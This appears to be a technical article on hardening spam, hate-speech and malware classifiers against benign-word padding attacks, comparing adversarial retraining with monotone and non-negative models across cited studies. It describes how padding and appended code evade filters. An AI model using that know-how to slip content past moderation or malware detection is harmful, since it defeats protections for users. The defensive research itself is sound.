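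Training can even make a search less reliable. The loss falls whenever the search fails to find a damaging addition, either because none exists or because the gradient has become a worse guide to finding one. An operator who sees only the training loss cannot tell which has happened. The operator can check the search by comparing it with an exhaustive one on a small problem. With a budget of one word, a 20-word text and a vocabulary of 30,000, there are only 630,000 additions to try. Trying all of them on each of a sample of messages shows how often the search misses the most damaging word. If it often misses with one word, its failure to find a damaging three-word addition is weak evidence that none exists.

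## Checking what retraining does to meaning and to innocent messages

Retraining on padded messages and worst-case training both add words to a harmful message and keep its harmful label. If the added words make the message acceptable, the filter learns from a mislabeled example. Even correctly labeled examples can make the filter treat ordinary words as signs of harm, or ignore words that do change what a message means. Testing only on padded spam will not reveal these problems.

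### Additions that change the true label

Let y(x) be the label that a careful reader would give a text x. Keeping the harmful label is correct only if

y(x + w) = y(x) for every addition w that the operator uses in training.

Whether this holds depends on the task and on the words.

| Task | Original | With added words | Does the label change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Cheap pills now | Cheap pills now meeting attached minutes regards | No |
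| Threats | I will hurt you | I will never hurt you | Yes |
| Hate speech | They are vermin | Anyone who writes "they are vermin" should lose their account | Usually |
| Film reviews | A dull film | Hardly a dull film | Yes |
| News topics | The bank raised its forecast | The online bank raised its forecast | Perhaps |

Padded spam nearly always meets the condition. Exceptions include a notice from an IT department that quotes an advertisement to warn staff about it. In the other tasks, one word can change the label.

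Hate speech with unrelated words added at the end, as in the attack by Gröndahl and colleagues, should also keep its label, as long as readers can tell where the added words begin.

An attacker gains nothing from added words that make a message harmless. Someone who wants to threaten a person will not write "I will never hurt you", so the operator can leave such additions out of training without losing protection. But they are hard to recognise. "Nobody should say this, but" sounds like condemnation, yet the insult that follows is still an insult. If the operator dropped every padded message that seemed to condemn something, attackers could use such phrases to evade the classifier.

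### The share of wrong examples

Even a few label-changing words on a long list can spoil many examples. If a share p of the words on the list change the label, and the operator draws k words for each message, the share of padded messages with the wrong label is

1 - (1 - p)^k.

With p at 1% and 30 words per message, this is 1 - 0.99^30, or about 26%. If the operator pads half of the harmful training messages, about 13% of all harmful examples have the wrong label.

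| Label-changing words on the list | 10 words per message | 30 words | 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| 1% | 10% | 26% | 63% |
| 5% | 40% | 79% | 99% |

The formula counts such a word as changing the label wherever it is added. This overstates the risk of a changed label when "never" is added at the end of an advertisement, and understates it for words that are harmless separately but change the meaning together.

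Worst-case training may produce more mislabeled examples than random draws do. A filter that handles negation well should give "I will never hurt you" a low harm score, so a search for the word that most lowers the score of "I will hurt you" will choose "never". Training then teaches the filter to treat the new sentence as a threat. The better the filter handles meaning, the more likely the search is to find such additions.

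Human checks of attacked texts suggest that the problem is common. In *Single Word Change is All You Need*, Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024) asked people whether texts altered by three attacks still fit their original labels. Their own attack, SP-Attack, replaces a single word, while the other two can change several.

| Attack | News articles that kept their topic | Film reviews that kept their verdict |
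|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 80% | 69% |
| CLARE | 82% | 83% |
| SP-Attack | 87% | 93% |

Between 7% and 31% of the altered texts therefore no longer fit their original labels. An operator who added them all to the training data with those labels would have mislabeled that share of them. These attacks mainly replace words, so the rates could be lower for attacks that add words, especially at the end of the text.

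### Checking padded messages before training

The most direct check is to have people label a random sample of the padded messages without seeing the original labels. If none of 300 messages has changed label, the true rate of label changes is probably below 1% (the 95% upper limit is about 3/300). If 15 have changed, the rate is probably between 3% and 8%.

The sample should include unaltered messages too, because people also disagree about those. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) used this design for images of handwritten digits. Each of 40 people labelled 100 images, half of them unaltered, and the researchers counted a label as changed only if at least 70% agreed on a new one. All 40 gave the same answer on 98 of the 100 unaltered images, so disagreement about the others came almost entirely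 from the alterations. People agree less about hate speech than about digits, so including unaltered messages is more important there.

One person can check a list of 200 words in a few minutes and remove any that could reverse or reframe a sentence. A list of ten thousand words taken automatically from legitimate mail would need a rule instead. The operator could draw mainly nouns and exclude negations and reporting verbs, such as "said" and "wrote". Gröndahl and colleagues left out stopwords, the very common function words that text-processing software often discards. Standard stopword lists usually include "not".

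No single rule based on part of speech suits every task. Opinion adjectives are the main risk in film reviews, but in news the nouns often determine the topic. A noun such as "lyrics" or "fiction" can also change how a reader interprets a violent sentence.

Software can screen more examples than people can. Chandler's (2025) article on work by Xu and colleagues, *A new way to test how well AI systems classify text*, describes using a language model to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. In their own paper, Xu and colleagues describe a numerical similarity score, with a cut-off of 0.8, as well as human annotators. They concede that such scores are only proxies and that usually only a person can verify that the label is unchanged. A current language model should recognise a plain negation, but an operator should compare its judgements with human labels before relying on it, particularly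 for quotation and sarcasm.

### Benign words as evidence of harm

Even if every padded message is still harmful, retraining can turn benign words into evidence of spam, as it did when Jorgensen and colleagues added 30 such words to training messages. This helps a filter catch padded spam, but legitimate messages contain the same words.

The naive Bayes calculation shows why the reversal comes so early. As before, the operator pads a share a of the spam with k words from a list of L. A word whose rate is p in spam and q in legitimate mail becomes evidence of spam when

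a × (k/L) × (1 - p) > q - p.

If half of the spam is padded with 30 words drawn from a list of 1,000, each listed word appears in roughly another 1.5% of the spam. A word therefore comes to indicate spam instead of legitimate mail if its rate in legitimate mail was higher by less than about 1.5 percentage points. Most words are rare, so this can include much of the list. With a list of only 200 words, the operator would have to draw six per message instead of 30 to keep the increase at 1.5%. Jorgensen and colleagues' filters also used how often each word occurred, and most of them did not work by simple counting, so the calculation explains their result only approximately.

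The next table gives the toy filter's scores for two innocent messages, again assuming that each benign word occurs in 10% of legitimate mail. The first message is "meeting minutes attached, regards". The second, "minutes of the meeting on cheap flights", contains one word that the filter associates with spam. The last column gives the score of "cheap pills now" padded with all four benign words. The filter flags any message that scores above 0.

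| Padding in training | First innocent message | Second innocent message | Padded advertisement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | -4.00 | -1.10 | -0.20 |
| 50 words from 1,000, half of the spam | -2.36 | -0.25 | 1.44 |
| 100 words from 1,000, half of the spam | -1.20 | 0.35 | 2.60 |
| 2 words from 4, half of the spam | 3.20 | 2.59 | 7.00 |
| 100 words from 1,000, half of both classes | -2.69 | -0.39 | 1.11 |
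| 2 words from 4, half of both classes | -1.52 | 0.23 | 2.28 |

The second message becomes a false positive while "meeting" and "minutes" still have slightly negative weights, because those weights are now too small to offset "cheap". With the list of four words, the first message scores 3.20, higher than the unpadded pill advertisement, which scores 2.8. Such a filter would block most ordinary office mail but would do extremely well in a test on padded spam.

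Jorgensen and colleagues set every threshold, before and after retraining, to give a precision of 0.9, so a filter that caught 900 spam messages also blocked 100 legitimate ones. Their results therefore do not show how much legitimate mail the retrained filters would have blocked at the old threshold. If retraining raises the scores of legitimate mail, keeping precision at 0.9 requires a higher threshold, which lowers recall. An operator who leaves the threshold alone gets more false positives instead. The effect on legitimate mail is easier to see from the share of legitimate messages that the filter blocks, measured separately for those that contain words from the list.

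Retraining can also raise a false positive rate that was low only by accident. Gröndahl and colleagues ran five two-class hate speech classifiers on tweets that were offensive but not hateful. Four accepted between 23% and 40% of the tweets, and the fifth accepted 89%. The fifth had a small vocabulary and replaced over 40% of the words in an average tweet with a marker for unknown words, which it associated with acceptable posts. If an operator retrained it on hateful posts padded with words outside that vocabulary, it could come to associate the marker with hate, and might then flag many posts just for containing unknown words.

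### Padding both classes

Adding the words to acceptable messages at the same rate prevents the reversal and also stops the filter from treating padding itself as a sign of harm. But in ordinary mail, "meeting" and "minutes" are real evidence that a message is legitimate, and padding both classes weakens that evidence. In the last row of the table, the filter no longer flags the first innocent message, but it still flags the one about cheap flights because the two benign words together now contribute only -0.27 instead of -1.6. With 100 words from the longer list, padding both classes keeps both innocent messages below the threshold.

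Jorgensen and colleagues tested a logistic regression filter that used only spam-related words, and so had no evidence from benign words. The attack did not affect it, but its recall never exceeded 0.723, compared with 0.986 for the ordinary filter on unpadded mail. Padding both classes need not remove all the evidence from benign words. The operator can pad acceptable messages more lightly than spam and compare several mixtures on unaltered mail, looking for one that brings padded spam above the threshold but leaves benign words with some negative weight.

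### Ignoring changes that matter

A filter can also become too stable, keeping the same verdict after a change that should alter it. Tramèr and colleagues call this excessive invariance and distinguish it from excessive sensitivity, where an irrelevant change alters the verdict. They show that retraining against attacks, which reduces sensitivity, can increase invariance.

Their reasoning carries over to added words. Let k*(x) be the smallest number of added words that can change the true label of a text x. If a filter classifies x correctly and keeps the same verdict whenever up to k words are added, and k is at least k*(x), then it must be wrong about at least one of the resulting texts. For "I will hurt you", k* is one. No filter can therefore classify all such texts correctly and also withstand every one-word addition. A sensible threat model has to limit which words the attacker can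 add, as well as how many.

No simple distance measure can draw this line exactly. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building a measure that always places texts or images with the same label closer together than those with different labels is as hard as solving the classification task itself. With such a measure, anyone could classify a new example perfectly by copying the label of its nearest labelled neighbour.

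The researchers tested the trade-off on handwritten digits, altering images so that people would read a different digit. In one set, they typically changed only about 25 pixels. An undefended network agreed with the new human labels on 80% of the images whose label had changed, while five networks built to resist small changes agreed on only 27% to 58%. The more strongly the researchers trained a network to resist changes, the less it agreed with people. Even networks trained against very small changes agreed with people less than an undefended one did.

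One network that Tramèr and colleagues tested came with a proof that, on at least 87% of the test images, it would keep giving the original, correct label as long as no pixel's brightness changed by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. They automatically made 100 altered images within that limit, and the network's labels matched people's on 63% of them. The labels matched on only 12% of another 50 images that one of the researchers had altered by hand. The proof was correct, but the limit allowed changes large enough to turn one digit into another. The ordinary test set could not expose this problem because it contained no such borderline images. A test set of hate speech with few quotations or condemnations would have the same gap.

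Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, looked for the trade-off in text. One of their tasks was to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. They trained BERT and RoBERTa with SAFER, which randomly replaces words with synonyms during training. They then attacked each model with synonyms, which should leave the answer unchanged, and with a single antonym, which should usually change it. An antonym attack succeeds if the model keeps its old answer.

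| Model and training | Accuracy on unaltered text | Synonym attack success | Antonym attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary | 84.0% | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| BERT, random synonyms | 83.8% | 10.6% | 63.3% |
| BERT, balanced | 84.7% | 25.7% | 34.3% |
| RoBERTa, ordinary | 87.7% | 30.9% | 55.9% |
| RoBERTa, random synonyms | 86.2% | 10.0% | 67.2% |
| RoBERTa, balanced | 87.4% | 27.5% | 33.0% |

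Training on synonyms made both models much harder to fool with synonyms but somewhat more likely to overlook an antonym. BERT's accuracy on unaltered text hardly changed, so an operator who checked only accuracy would have missed the effect.

The balanced method trains on both kinds of change. For each text x, it makes a version s with synonyms and a version o with antonyms, and adds this penalty to the usual loss:

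max(0, d(x, s) + m - d(x, o)).

Here d is the distance between the model's internal representations of two texts, and m is a margin. The penalty is zero when the antonym version is farther from the original than the synonym version by at least m. The balanced models resisted antonyms far better but lost much of the protection against synonyms.

Retraining does not always cause this trade-off. Another training method in the same study, A2T, cut the success rate of synonym attacks on BERT to 21.7%, while the rate for antonym attacks stayed at about 57%. When Chen and colleagues added or removed negation instead of using antonyms, they found a trade-off in a task about duplicate questions but no significant one in the task shown in the table. Negation is the closest of these tests to word insertion, so the evidence for insertion is mixed. Chen and colleagues also tried adding toxic words to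 comments, but that attack already succeeded almost every time, so the test could not show whether there was a trade-off.

An operator can apply the same idea to added words by training on contrasting examples. "I will hurt you" followed by unrelated benign words keeps the harmful label, while "he wrote 'I will hurt you' and the police arrested him" is labelled acceptable. This teaches the filter that some additions change a message's meaning, but it may also teach the filter to accept threats that attackers disguise as quotations. The operator should therefore include such disguised threats among the harmful examples.

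### Single-word changes

Xu and colleagues also measured how much individual words can affect a classifier's output. A word's flip capability is the share of correctly classified texts whose predicted label can be changed by replacing one word in the text with that word. The classifier's robustness score is 100% minus the average flip capability of all the words in its vocabulary.

They calculated both exactly for BERT by trying every word in every position. For news articles, 95% of words could each flip at least 6.5% of the texts. For film reviews, the figure was at least 12.4%. The most powerful 0.1% of the vocabulary, about 30 words, could flip up to 38.7% of the articles and 49.4% of the reviews.

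Chandler's article makes a different claim, that this 0.1% of words could account for almost half of all reversals. The average word could flip 16.2% of the film reviews. Even if each of the 30 strongest words flipped every review, they would account for only about 0.6% of all pairs of a review and a word that flips it. Knowing the strongest words makes an attack easy, but preventing the attacker from using them would leave the classifier vulnerable to thousands of others.

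SP-Defense retrains the classifier on texts with one word replaced. Some replacements are random, some are chosen using the gradient, and some are words much more common in another class, which makes them similar to benign words. The table shows the defence's effect on BERT.

| Dataset | Accuracy on unaltered text, before and after | SP-Attack success, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| News topics | 93.7%, 94.3% | 82.7%, 33.7% |
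| Film reviews (MR) | 87.7%, 87.5% | 93.5%, 61.8% |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 80.6%, 79.3% | 82.1%, 68.8% |
| Hate speech | 94.5%, 93.7% | 92.1%, 64.4% |

Accuracy fell by at most 1.3 percentage points, and the same was true of the smaller DistilBERT. However, the defence did not reduce the attack's success rate against DistilBERT on the first set of film reviews, where it stayed at about 73%.

The robustness score counts every changed verdict as a failure, even if the text's meaning has changed. If "terrible" replaces "wonderful" in a review, the classifier should change its verdict, but that lowers the score. After SP-Defense, BERT's score on training reviews rose from 86.4% to 99.8%. Some of that gain could come from BERT ignoring words that should change its verdict, and an antonym test like the one by Chen and colleagues would show how much.

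### Measured costs on unaltered text

Retraining can do much more harm than it did in Xu and colleagues' tests. In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025) retrained BERT and RoBERTa on three unaltered texts for every attacked one. They used Jigsaw, a collection of human-written comments, and ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about minority groups. The attack replaced words instead of adding them.

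| Classifier and dataset | Unaltered text, before and after | Attacked text, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | 94.9%, 88.7% | 0.0%, 65.8% |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 94.5%, 83.6% | 0.0%, 59.1% |
| BERT, ToxiGen | 82.3%, 82.9% | 0.2%, 45.3% |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 86.2%, 86.5% | 0.0%, 58.9% |

On Jigsaw, retraining lowered accuracy on unaltered comments by 6.1 percentage points for BERT and 10.9 for RoBERTa. On ToxiGen, it did not lower accuracy on unaltered text, and accuracy on attacked text rose to 45.3% for BERT and 58.9% for RoBERTa.

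On Jigsaw, retraining reduced accuracy largely on innocent comments. Only 7.9% of the comments were toxic, so a classifier that accepted everything would have been right 92.1% of the time, more often than either retrained model. The retrained RoBERTa misclassified 16.4% of the comments. Even if it missed every toxic comment, it must have flagged at least 9% of the acceptable ones, and considerably more if it caught most of the toxic ones.

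The gains under attack are measured from accuracies close to zero because Furniturewala and Zubiaga tested on texts that had already fooled the original classifier. Against RoBERTa, the attack had worked on only about a third of the Jigsaw comments. Many of the attacks also made the classifier flag acceptable text, whereas inserting benign words is meant to get abusive text past it. Of the 5,026 successful attacks on BERT with Jigsaw, at least 4,443 must have started from acceptable comments, since the test set contained only 583 toxic ones. The Jigsaw figures are therefore weak evidence of how well retraining stops people from hiding abuse.

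Furniturewala and Zubiaga attribute the difference between the datasets to how the classifiers work internally. On Jigsaw, much of the verdict depended on a single attention head, one of the 144 components in each model that weight the parts of a text. On ToxiGen, the verdict depended on many heads, and they suggest that this let the models learn from attacked text without disrupting their handling of ordinary text. Two datasets are too few to establish this explanation. A different defence on Jigsaw, which switched off two attention heads without any retraining, corrected 66% of BERT's attacked texts and 73% of RoBERTa's, while lowering accuracy on unaltered comments by less than one percentage point. The large loss of accuracy on Jigsaw therefore came from this form of retraining and was not inevitable for every defence.

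## Choosing a model whose harm score added words cannot lower

As the insertion budget grows, worst-case training pushes the negative weights of a word-based filter towards zero. An operator can go straight to that limit by choosing a monotone classifier, whose harm score never falls when someone adds words to a text. For a text x and any addition w,

s(x + w) ≥ s(x).

With such a model, the operator doesn't need to assume anything about which words the attacker will add or how many, because even an attacker who knows every detail of the filter gains nothing by adding words. The operator still has to assume that the attacker only adds words, and gives up most of the evidence that a message is acceptable.

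### Non-negative weights

The proof is short for a filter that sums the weights of the words present. Adding words changes the score by the total weight of those not already in the message:

s(x + w) - s(x) = Σ weight of each new word.

If no weight is negative, added words cannot lower the score, so a flagged message stays flagged. With a threshold of 0, the bias has to be negative. An empty message's score equals the bias, and no word can lower it, so a positive bias would make the filter flag every message.

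The toy filter shows the cost. The table compares the original with two versions in which the negative weights are zero.

| Message | Original | Negative weights at zero, bias -1.0 | Negative weights at zero, bias -1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable, containing "cheap", "meeting" and "attached" | -1.2 | 0.5 | -0.1 |
| Spam whose only telling word is "cheap" | 0.5 | 0.5 | -0.1 |
| "Cheap pills now" | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
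| "Cheap pills now" with all four benign words | -0.2 | 2.8 | 2.2 |

Without negative weights, the filter flags the acceptable message. Moving the bias to -1.6 clears it, but the filter then misses the spam message that relies on "cheap". The two messages get the same score whatever the bias, so no threshold can separate them. With a bias of -1.6, the filter still flags five of the six spam messages from the earlier threat model however many benign words the attacker adds, while four added words get all six past the original filter.

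Other designs cannot avoid this conflict. If a filter blocks a harmful message no matter what words are added, it must also block any acceptable message that contains the harmful one.

### Experiments with non-negative models

*Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* describes a simple way to train such a filter. After each step of gradient descent, the program sets any negative weight to zero. Later steps can then adjust the bias and the other weights, which doesn't happen if the operator zeroes the negative weights only after training. Legitimate mail still matters in training because it determines how negative the bias should be.

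The researchers trained logistic regression filters on two public email collections, using the 10,000 most common words in each. Their attacker knew all the weights and could add any words but could not remove or change existing ones.

| Collection and filter | Added words that got all spam through | Accuracy without attack | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006, ordinary | 7 | 96.5% | 0.974 | 0.993 |
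| 2006, non-negative | No number works | 82.6% | 0.912 | 0.820 |
| 2007, ordinary | 4 | 99.7% | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| 2007, non-negative | No number works | 93.6% | 0.962 | 0.940 |

If the test messages had the same mix of spam and legitimate mail as the full collections, the non-negative filters blocked about 15% of legitimate mail in 2006 and 7% in 2007. Few email providers could accept that. The paper argues that some loss of accuracy is worthwhile because the ordinary filters fail completely under attack, but whether it is worthwhile depends on how common the attack is. On the 2006 figures, the non-negative filter catches more spam overall only if spammers pad more than about 17% of their messages with well-chosen words. The threshold is about 6% on the 2007 figures.

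A neural network is monotone if every layer has non-negative weights and no activation function decreases. Raising any input then cannot lower any layer's output. Constraining only the last layer is not enough, because an added word might lower that layer's inputs. The network also needs a single output for harm. Many text classifiers instead score each class separately and use a function called softmax to convert the scores into probabilities that sum to one. An added word can then lower the probability of harm by raising the score for acceptable text, even if every weight is non-negative.

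The same paper tests MalConv, a network that reads the raw bytes of Windows programs. An attacker can append an unused section to a program without changing what the program does. This attack got 95.4% of 1,000 malicious files past the ordinary network but only 0.6% past the non-negative version. Without the attack, the non-negative version was less accurate than the ordinary network, at 89.4% compared with 94.1%.

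In theory, no file should have evaded the non-negative network. Some did because MalConv pads short files to a fixed length with a special value. Malicious files tended to be shorter, so the network had learned to treat padding as a slight sign of malware. The appended section replaced some of the padding, so the attack removed evidence of malware as well as adding it. A text classifier that pads short messages or truncates long ones could fail in the same way, even if all its weights are non-negative.

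The loss in accuracy can be much smaller. Kouzemtchenko (2018), in *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions*, compares the negative weights in a malware detector to rules of the form "A and B and not C", which an attacker can defeat by adding C. Banning negative weights in a network that detects Android malware cut the attack's success rate from 96.7% to zero. Without an attack, the share of malware missed stayed at 6.29%, and the false positive rate rose from 0.21% to 0.75%.

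Kouzemtchenko also tried penalising negative weights instead of banning them, hoping to keep some useful ones. The best network trained this way missed more malware and flagged more harmless apps than the one with the ban, and the attack succeeded against it more often, 18.86% of the time. This may be because a later layer can multiply a small negative weight into a large effect.

### Evidence of legitimacy that attackers cannot fake

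A monotone classifier can still use evidence that a message is acceptable if an attacker has no way to add it. In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) considered in which direction an attacker could easily change each feature of a Windows malware detector. For example, a program signed by Microsoft is probably harmless, and a malware author can remove such a signature but not forge one, so they used a feature that equals 1 when the signature is missing. They dropped features that attackers could easily change in either direction, such as the internet addresses a program contacts.

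An email filter could use the same method with a feature that equals 1 when the recipient has never written to the sender, since a spammer cannot change that value to 0 by adding words.

For each of five dates, Incer and colleagues trained boosted decision trees on scans of programs from before that date and tested them on later scans. The monotone classifier detected 61.9% of malware on average at a false positive rate of 1.0%, while an ordinary classifier detected 74.6% at 0.9%. They call this drop of about 13 percentage points the cost of security. But the ordinary classifier also had features that the monotone one had to give up, so the monotone constraint does not explain the whole drop.

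They recovered most of it by running both classifiers, each with a stricter threshold, and flagging a program if either one did. The pair detected 73% of malware at a false positive rate of about 1%. The monotone classifier caught 56% by itself, and no permitted change could hide those programs. An attacker could still hide the other 17%, which only the ordinary classifier caught.

The toy filter benefits in the same way. If the operator runs the original alongside the non-negative version with a bias of -1.6, the pair flags all six spam messages without padding and five of the six with any amount of it. The exception is the "cheap" message, which a spammer can get through by adding "meeting". The pair also accepts the message containing "cheap", "meeting" and "attached".

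### Judging the parts of a message separately

In multiple-instance learning, the classifier splits each message into parts, called instances, and treats the message as harmful if any part is harmful. An operator only has to label whole messages for training. The method assumes that a spam message has at least one spam part and that every part of a legitimate message is legitimate.

Jorgensen and colleagues used a form of logistic regression that gives each part a probability p of being spam and combines the parts as follows:

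P(message is spam) = 1 - (1 - p₁)(1 - p₂) ... (1 - pₙ).

Adding a new part can never lower this probability, but adding words to an existing part can, so the protection depends on how the classifier splits the message. Of the four methods tested, one cuts the message in half, and another sorts its words into spam-like, neutral and benign groups according to how often each word occurred in spam and legitimate training mail. The other two each produce two versions of the message by comparing it with typical spam and typical legitimate mail.

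Sorting words by type would protect the toy filter. "Cheap pills now" goes into one part, which has a score of 2.8 and a probability of 0.94. The four benign words go into another, which has a score of -4.0 and a probability of 0.02. Combining the two parts gives a probability of 0.94, compared with 0.45 when the filter scores all seven words together.

The next table shows how the four splits did in the earlier logistic regression test, where Jorgensen and colleagues padded half of the test spam and held precision at 0.9. None of these classifiers was trained on padded messages.

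| Classifier | Recall, no attack | Recall, 500 words added |
|---|---|---|
| Split by word type | 0.963 | 0.927 |
| Split in half | 0.972 | 0.673 |
| Split by projection onto typical messages | 0.938 | 0.607 |
| Split by subtraction of typical messages | 0.974 | 0.565 |
| Logistic regression, no split | 0.986 | 0.567 |

Assuming recall on the unpadded half of the spam did not change, the filter that split messages by word type caught about 89% of the padded messages, while logistic regression caught about 15%. Splitting by subtraction worked no better than leaving the message whole, so multiple-instance learning does not protect a filter by itself.

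Splitting a message in half works if the spammer puts a modest block of benign words at one end. A larger block extends into both halves, and recall began to fall sharply once the attack added more than 50 words. Jorgensen and colleagues also designed an attack against this method, inserting three benign words before and after every six words of the message. With the same 500 words, recall dropped from 0.673 to 0.506, which means the classifier caught almost none of the padded spam. The other three methods ignore word positions, so this attack was no worse for them than adding the words at the end.

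The split by word type is not fully monotone either. When Jorgensen and colleagues discarded the neutral and benign groups, padding had no effect on the classifier, but its recall never exceeded 0.757. The full version had higher recall, so those groups must have contributed to it. They may have helped the classifier detect that a message lacked the words usual in legitimate mail, and a spammer can remove that evidence by adding those words.

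The results against a fully informed attacker, who added every benign word among the features, fit this explanation. Recall fell to 0.743 for the split by word type, close to the limit without the other groups. That split's precision was 0.772, so more than a fifth of the messages it flagged were legitimate. The other three splits had a recall of 0.466 or less. Jorgensen and colleagues considered all the classifiers defeated in practice by this attack.

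The non-negative filter in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* had a precision of 0.912 and a recall of 0.820 on mail from the same 2006 collection. The paper presents this as an improvement on the split by word type, but the comparison does not show which method is better, because the non-negative filter had 10,000 features instead of 500 and did not have to learn from one small batch of mail at a time.

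### Why a maximum keeps evidence that a sum loses

Herzog and colleagues attribute the weakness of ordinary classifiers to how these classifiers combine features. A linear filter adds up one number per word. The first layer of a neural network with bag-of-words input adds up one list of numbers per word, position by position, and each position is called a channel. In either sum, negative contributions can cancel positive ones. Even without cancellation, many small contributions can accumulate in a channel that later layers treat as evidence of legitimacy.

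Max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each channel. If r(S) is the list of largest values for a set of features S, and the attacker adds a set A, then

r(S ∪ A) = max(r(S), r(A)) ≥ r(S), channel by channel.

Nothing the attacker adds can lower a channel, and an added feature has no effect unless it exceeds the current maximum in some channel. But the attacker can still lower the harm score by raising a channel that counts as evidence of legitimacy. To prevent this, the output must also be monotone, with no negative weight on any channel.

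A version of the toy filter with two channels shows both steps. One channel holds the largest positive weight among the words present, and the other holds the magnitude of the most negative weight. The middle column shows the score when the second channel is subtracted from the first, and the last column shows the score when the second channel is ignored. The bias is -1.0 in both columns.

| Message | Sum | Maxima, benign channel subtracted | Maxima, monotone output |
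|---|---|---|---|
| "Cheap pills now" | 2.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| "Cheap pills now" with four benign words | -0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| "Cheap" with four benign words | -2.5 | -0.4 | 0.5 |
| Acceptable, with "cheap", "meeting" and "attached" | -1.2 | -0.4 | 0.5 |

With maxima, the three benign words after "meeting" have no further effect, so the classifier still flags the full advertisement, but it misses the message that relies on "cheap". With the monotone output, it flags both, but also flags the acceptable message. Maxima also discard some evidence of harm, since "cheap" and "now" add nothing to the score once "pills" is present.

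Herzog and colleagues built MalSets, an Android malware detector, on this principle. A general text encoder turns each feature of an app, such as a permission it requests, into a list of numbers. A small network processes each feature separately, max-pooling combines the results, and a linear layer with only non-negative weights produces the score. The small network's weights can be negative because an added feature cannot change how the network processes the existing ones. The encoder also lets the detector use features that first appear after training, which made up 85% of the distinct features in the test period.

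They trained the detectors on apps from 2021, updated them each month with 400 newly labelled apps, and tested them on 30 months of later apps from Google Play. The table shows F1 without an attack and how often the white-box attack described earlier succeeded.

| Detector | F1 without attack | White-box evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Sums, fixed vocabulary | 37.5 | 100.0% |
| Sums, fixed vocabulary, last layer non-negative | 17.5 | 100.0% |
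| Sums, fixed vocabulary, all layers non-negative | 13.1 | 0.0% |
| Maxima, fixed vocabulary | 45.7 | 99.5% |
| Maxima, open vocabulary | 48.1 | 96.5% |
| Sums, open vocabulary, monotone output | 36.3 | 0.0% |
| Maxima, open vocabulary, monotone output (MalSets) | 38.4 | 0.0% |

Max-pooling alone gave almost no protection against an attacker who knew the model. The zeros in the table follow from the design, so the experiment mainly measures how much F1 the design loses. MalSets lost about a fifth of the F1 of its unconstrained counterpart. The first detector in the table lost almost two thirds when all its weights had to be non-negative, although Kouzemtchenko had found little loss with the same type of network on older apps. An operator therefore has to measure the loss on recent data.

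The open vocabulary helped because it let a monotone detector tell more malicious apps apart from harmless ones. Herzog and colleagues report that such a detector could not tell 32% of malware apart from harmless apps with a vocabulary of 10,000 features, 14% with 100,000 and 3% with no fixed vocabulary.

Without an attack, two existing detectors beat MalSets, with F1 scores of 39.6 and 43.6. MalSets led under attack, but its lead was modest once the other detectors could learn from attacked apps in their monthly updates. It scored 38.4, and the best detector without a monotone output scored 36.7. When attackers also altered the malware enough to keep it from being selected for labelling, the best score without a monotone output fell to 34.1. Frequent retraining recovered much of the loss in these tests, but it depended on analysts seeing enough of the attacks.

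### Robust detectors as monotone ones

Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) prove in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* that an attacker can never turn a verdict of "malicious" into "harmless" if the attacker's changes can only raise the detector's features and the detector is monotone in those features. They also prove a converse, that every robust detector can be written as a monotone one after some re-mapping of its features, so monotone classifiers are more general than they seem.

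To see why, suppose a detector that flags an item will still flag it after any change the attacker is permitted to make. We can define a feature that equals 1 if the detector flags an item and 0 if it does not. The attacker cannot lower this feature from 1 to 0, and a classifier that outputs it is monotone.

The result shows that a monotone classifier with better features could have a smaller loss than the one Incer and colleagues measured. It does not show how to find a good re-mapping, because in this example the new feature is as hard to compute as the original verdict. The result also concerns attackers who can repeat their changes without limit, so a filter that only has to withstand three added words need not be monotone.

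The choice of features also matters in practice. Gimenez and colleagues trained a monotone network on a standard set of malware features, some of which are proportions. An attacker can lower the proportion of one byte by adding other bytes, so the guarantee did not apply. The network withstood attacks on 71.5% of malware samples, compared with 82.0% for an ordinary network. A text filter that divides word counts by message length would have the same flaw.

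The monotone network withstood every attack when it used 40 features chosen by hand because attackers would find them hard to reduce. However, it ranked a random malicious program above a random harmless one only 69.0% of the time. An ordinary network using the same 40 features did so 89.9% of the time and also withstood every attack in the test, but nothing guarantees that it would withstand others.

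Gimenez and colleagues then trained a network to learn the re-mapping from 1,033 examples of attacked programs. The network combines the original features into new ones that the known attacks do not lower, and feeds those to a monotone classifier. It withstood attacks on 96.0% of samples and ranked programs correctly 93.0% of the time. Its protection is less general, because an attack unlike the examples could still lower the new features.

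### From malware to text

Adding harmless code to malware does not undo what the malicious code does, and an advertisement with padding is usually still an advertisement. Threats and abuse fit the monotone assumption less well. A monotone classifier that flags "I will hurt you" must also flag "I will never hurt you" and a news report that quotes the threat. That may be tolerable if a person reviews each flagged text, but a filter that automatically deletes flagged texts would remove a lot of speech that reports or condemns abuse.

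An operator can keep some context by scoring each sentence with an ordinary transformer and taking the highest score. The transformer can recognise a negation within a sentence, and no sentence added before or after a threat can lower the result. But an attacker can put benign words inside the threatening sentence, or leave out the full stop so that added words join it. Scoring every run of up to 20 consecutive words avoids relying on punctuation. A threat of up to 20 words is then one of the runs, so adding text around it cannot lower the score. However, a 200-word message has 3,810 such runs, and the method still fails if the attacker inserts words into the threat itself.

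*Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* applies a related idea to a log of a running program's actions. Each new line can raise the estimated probability that the program is malicious, but never lower it. A chat service could score conversations the same way, so that friendly messages after a threat would not lower the score.

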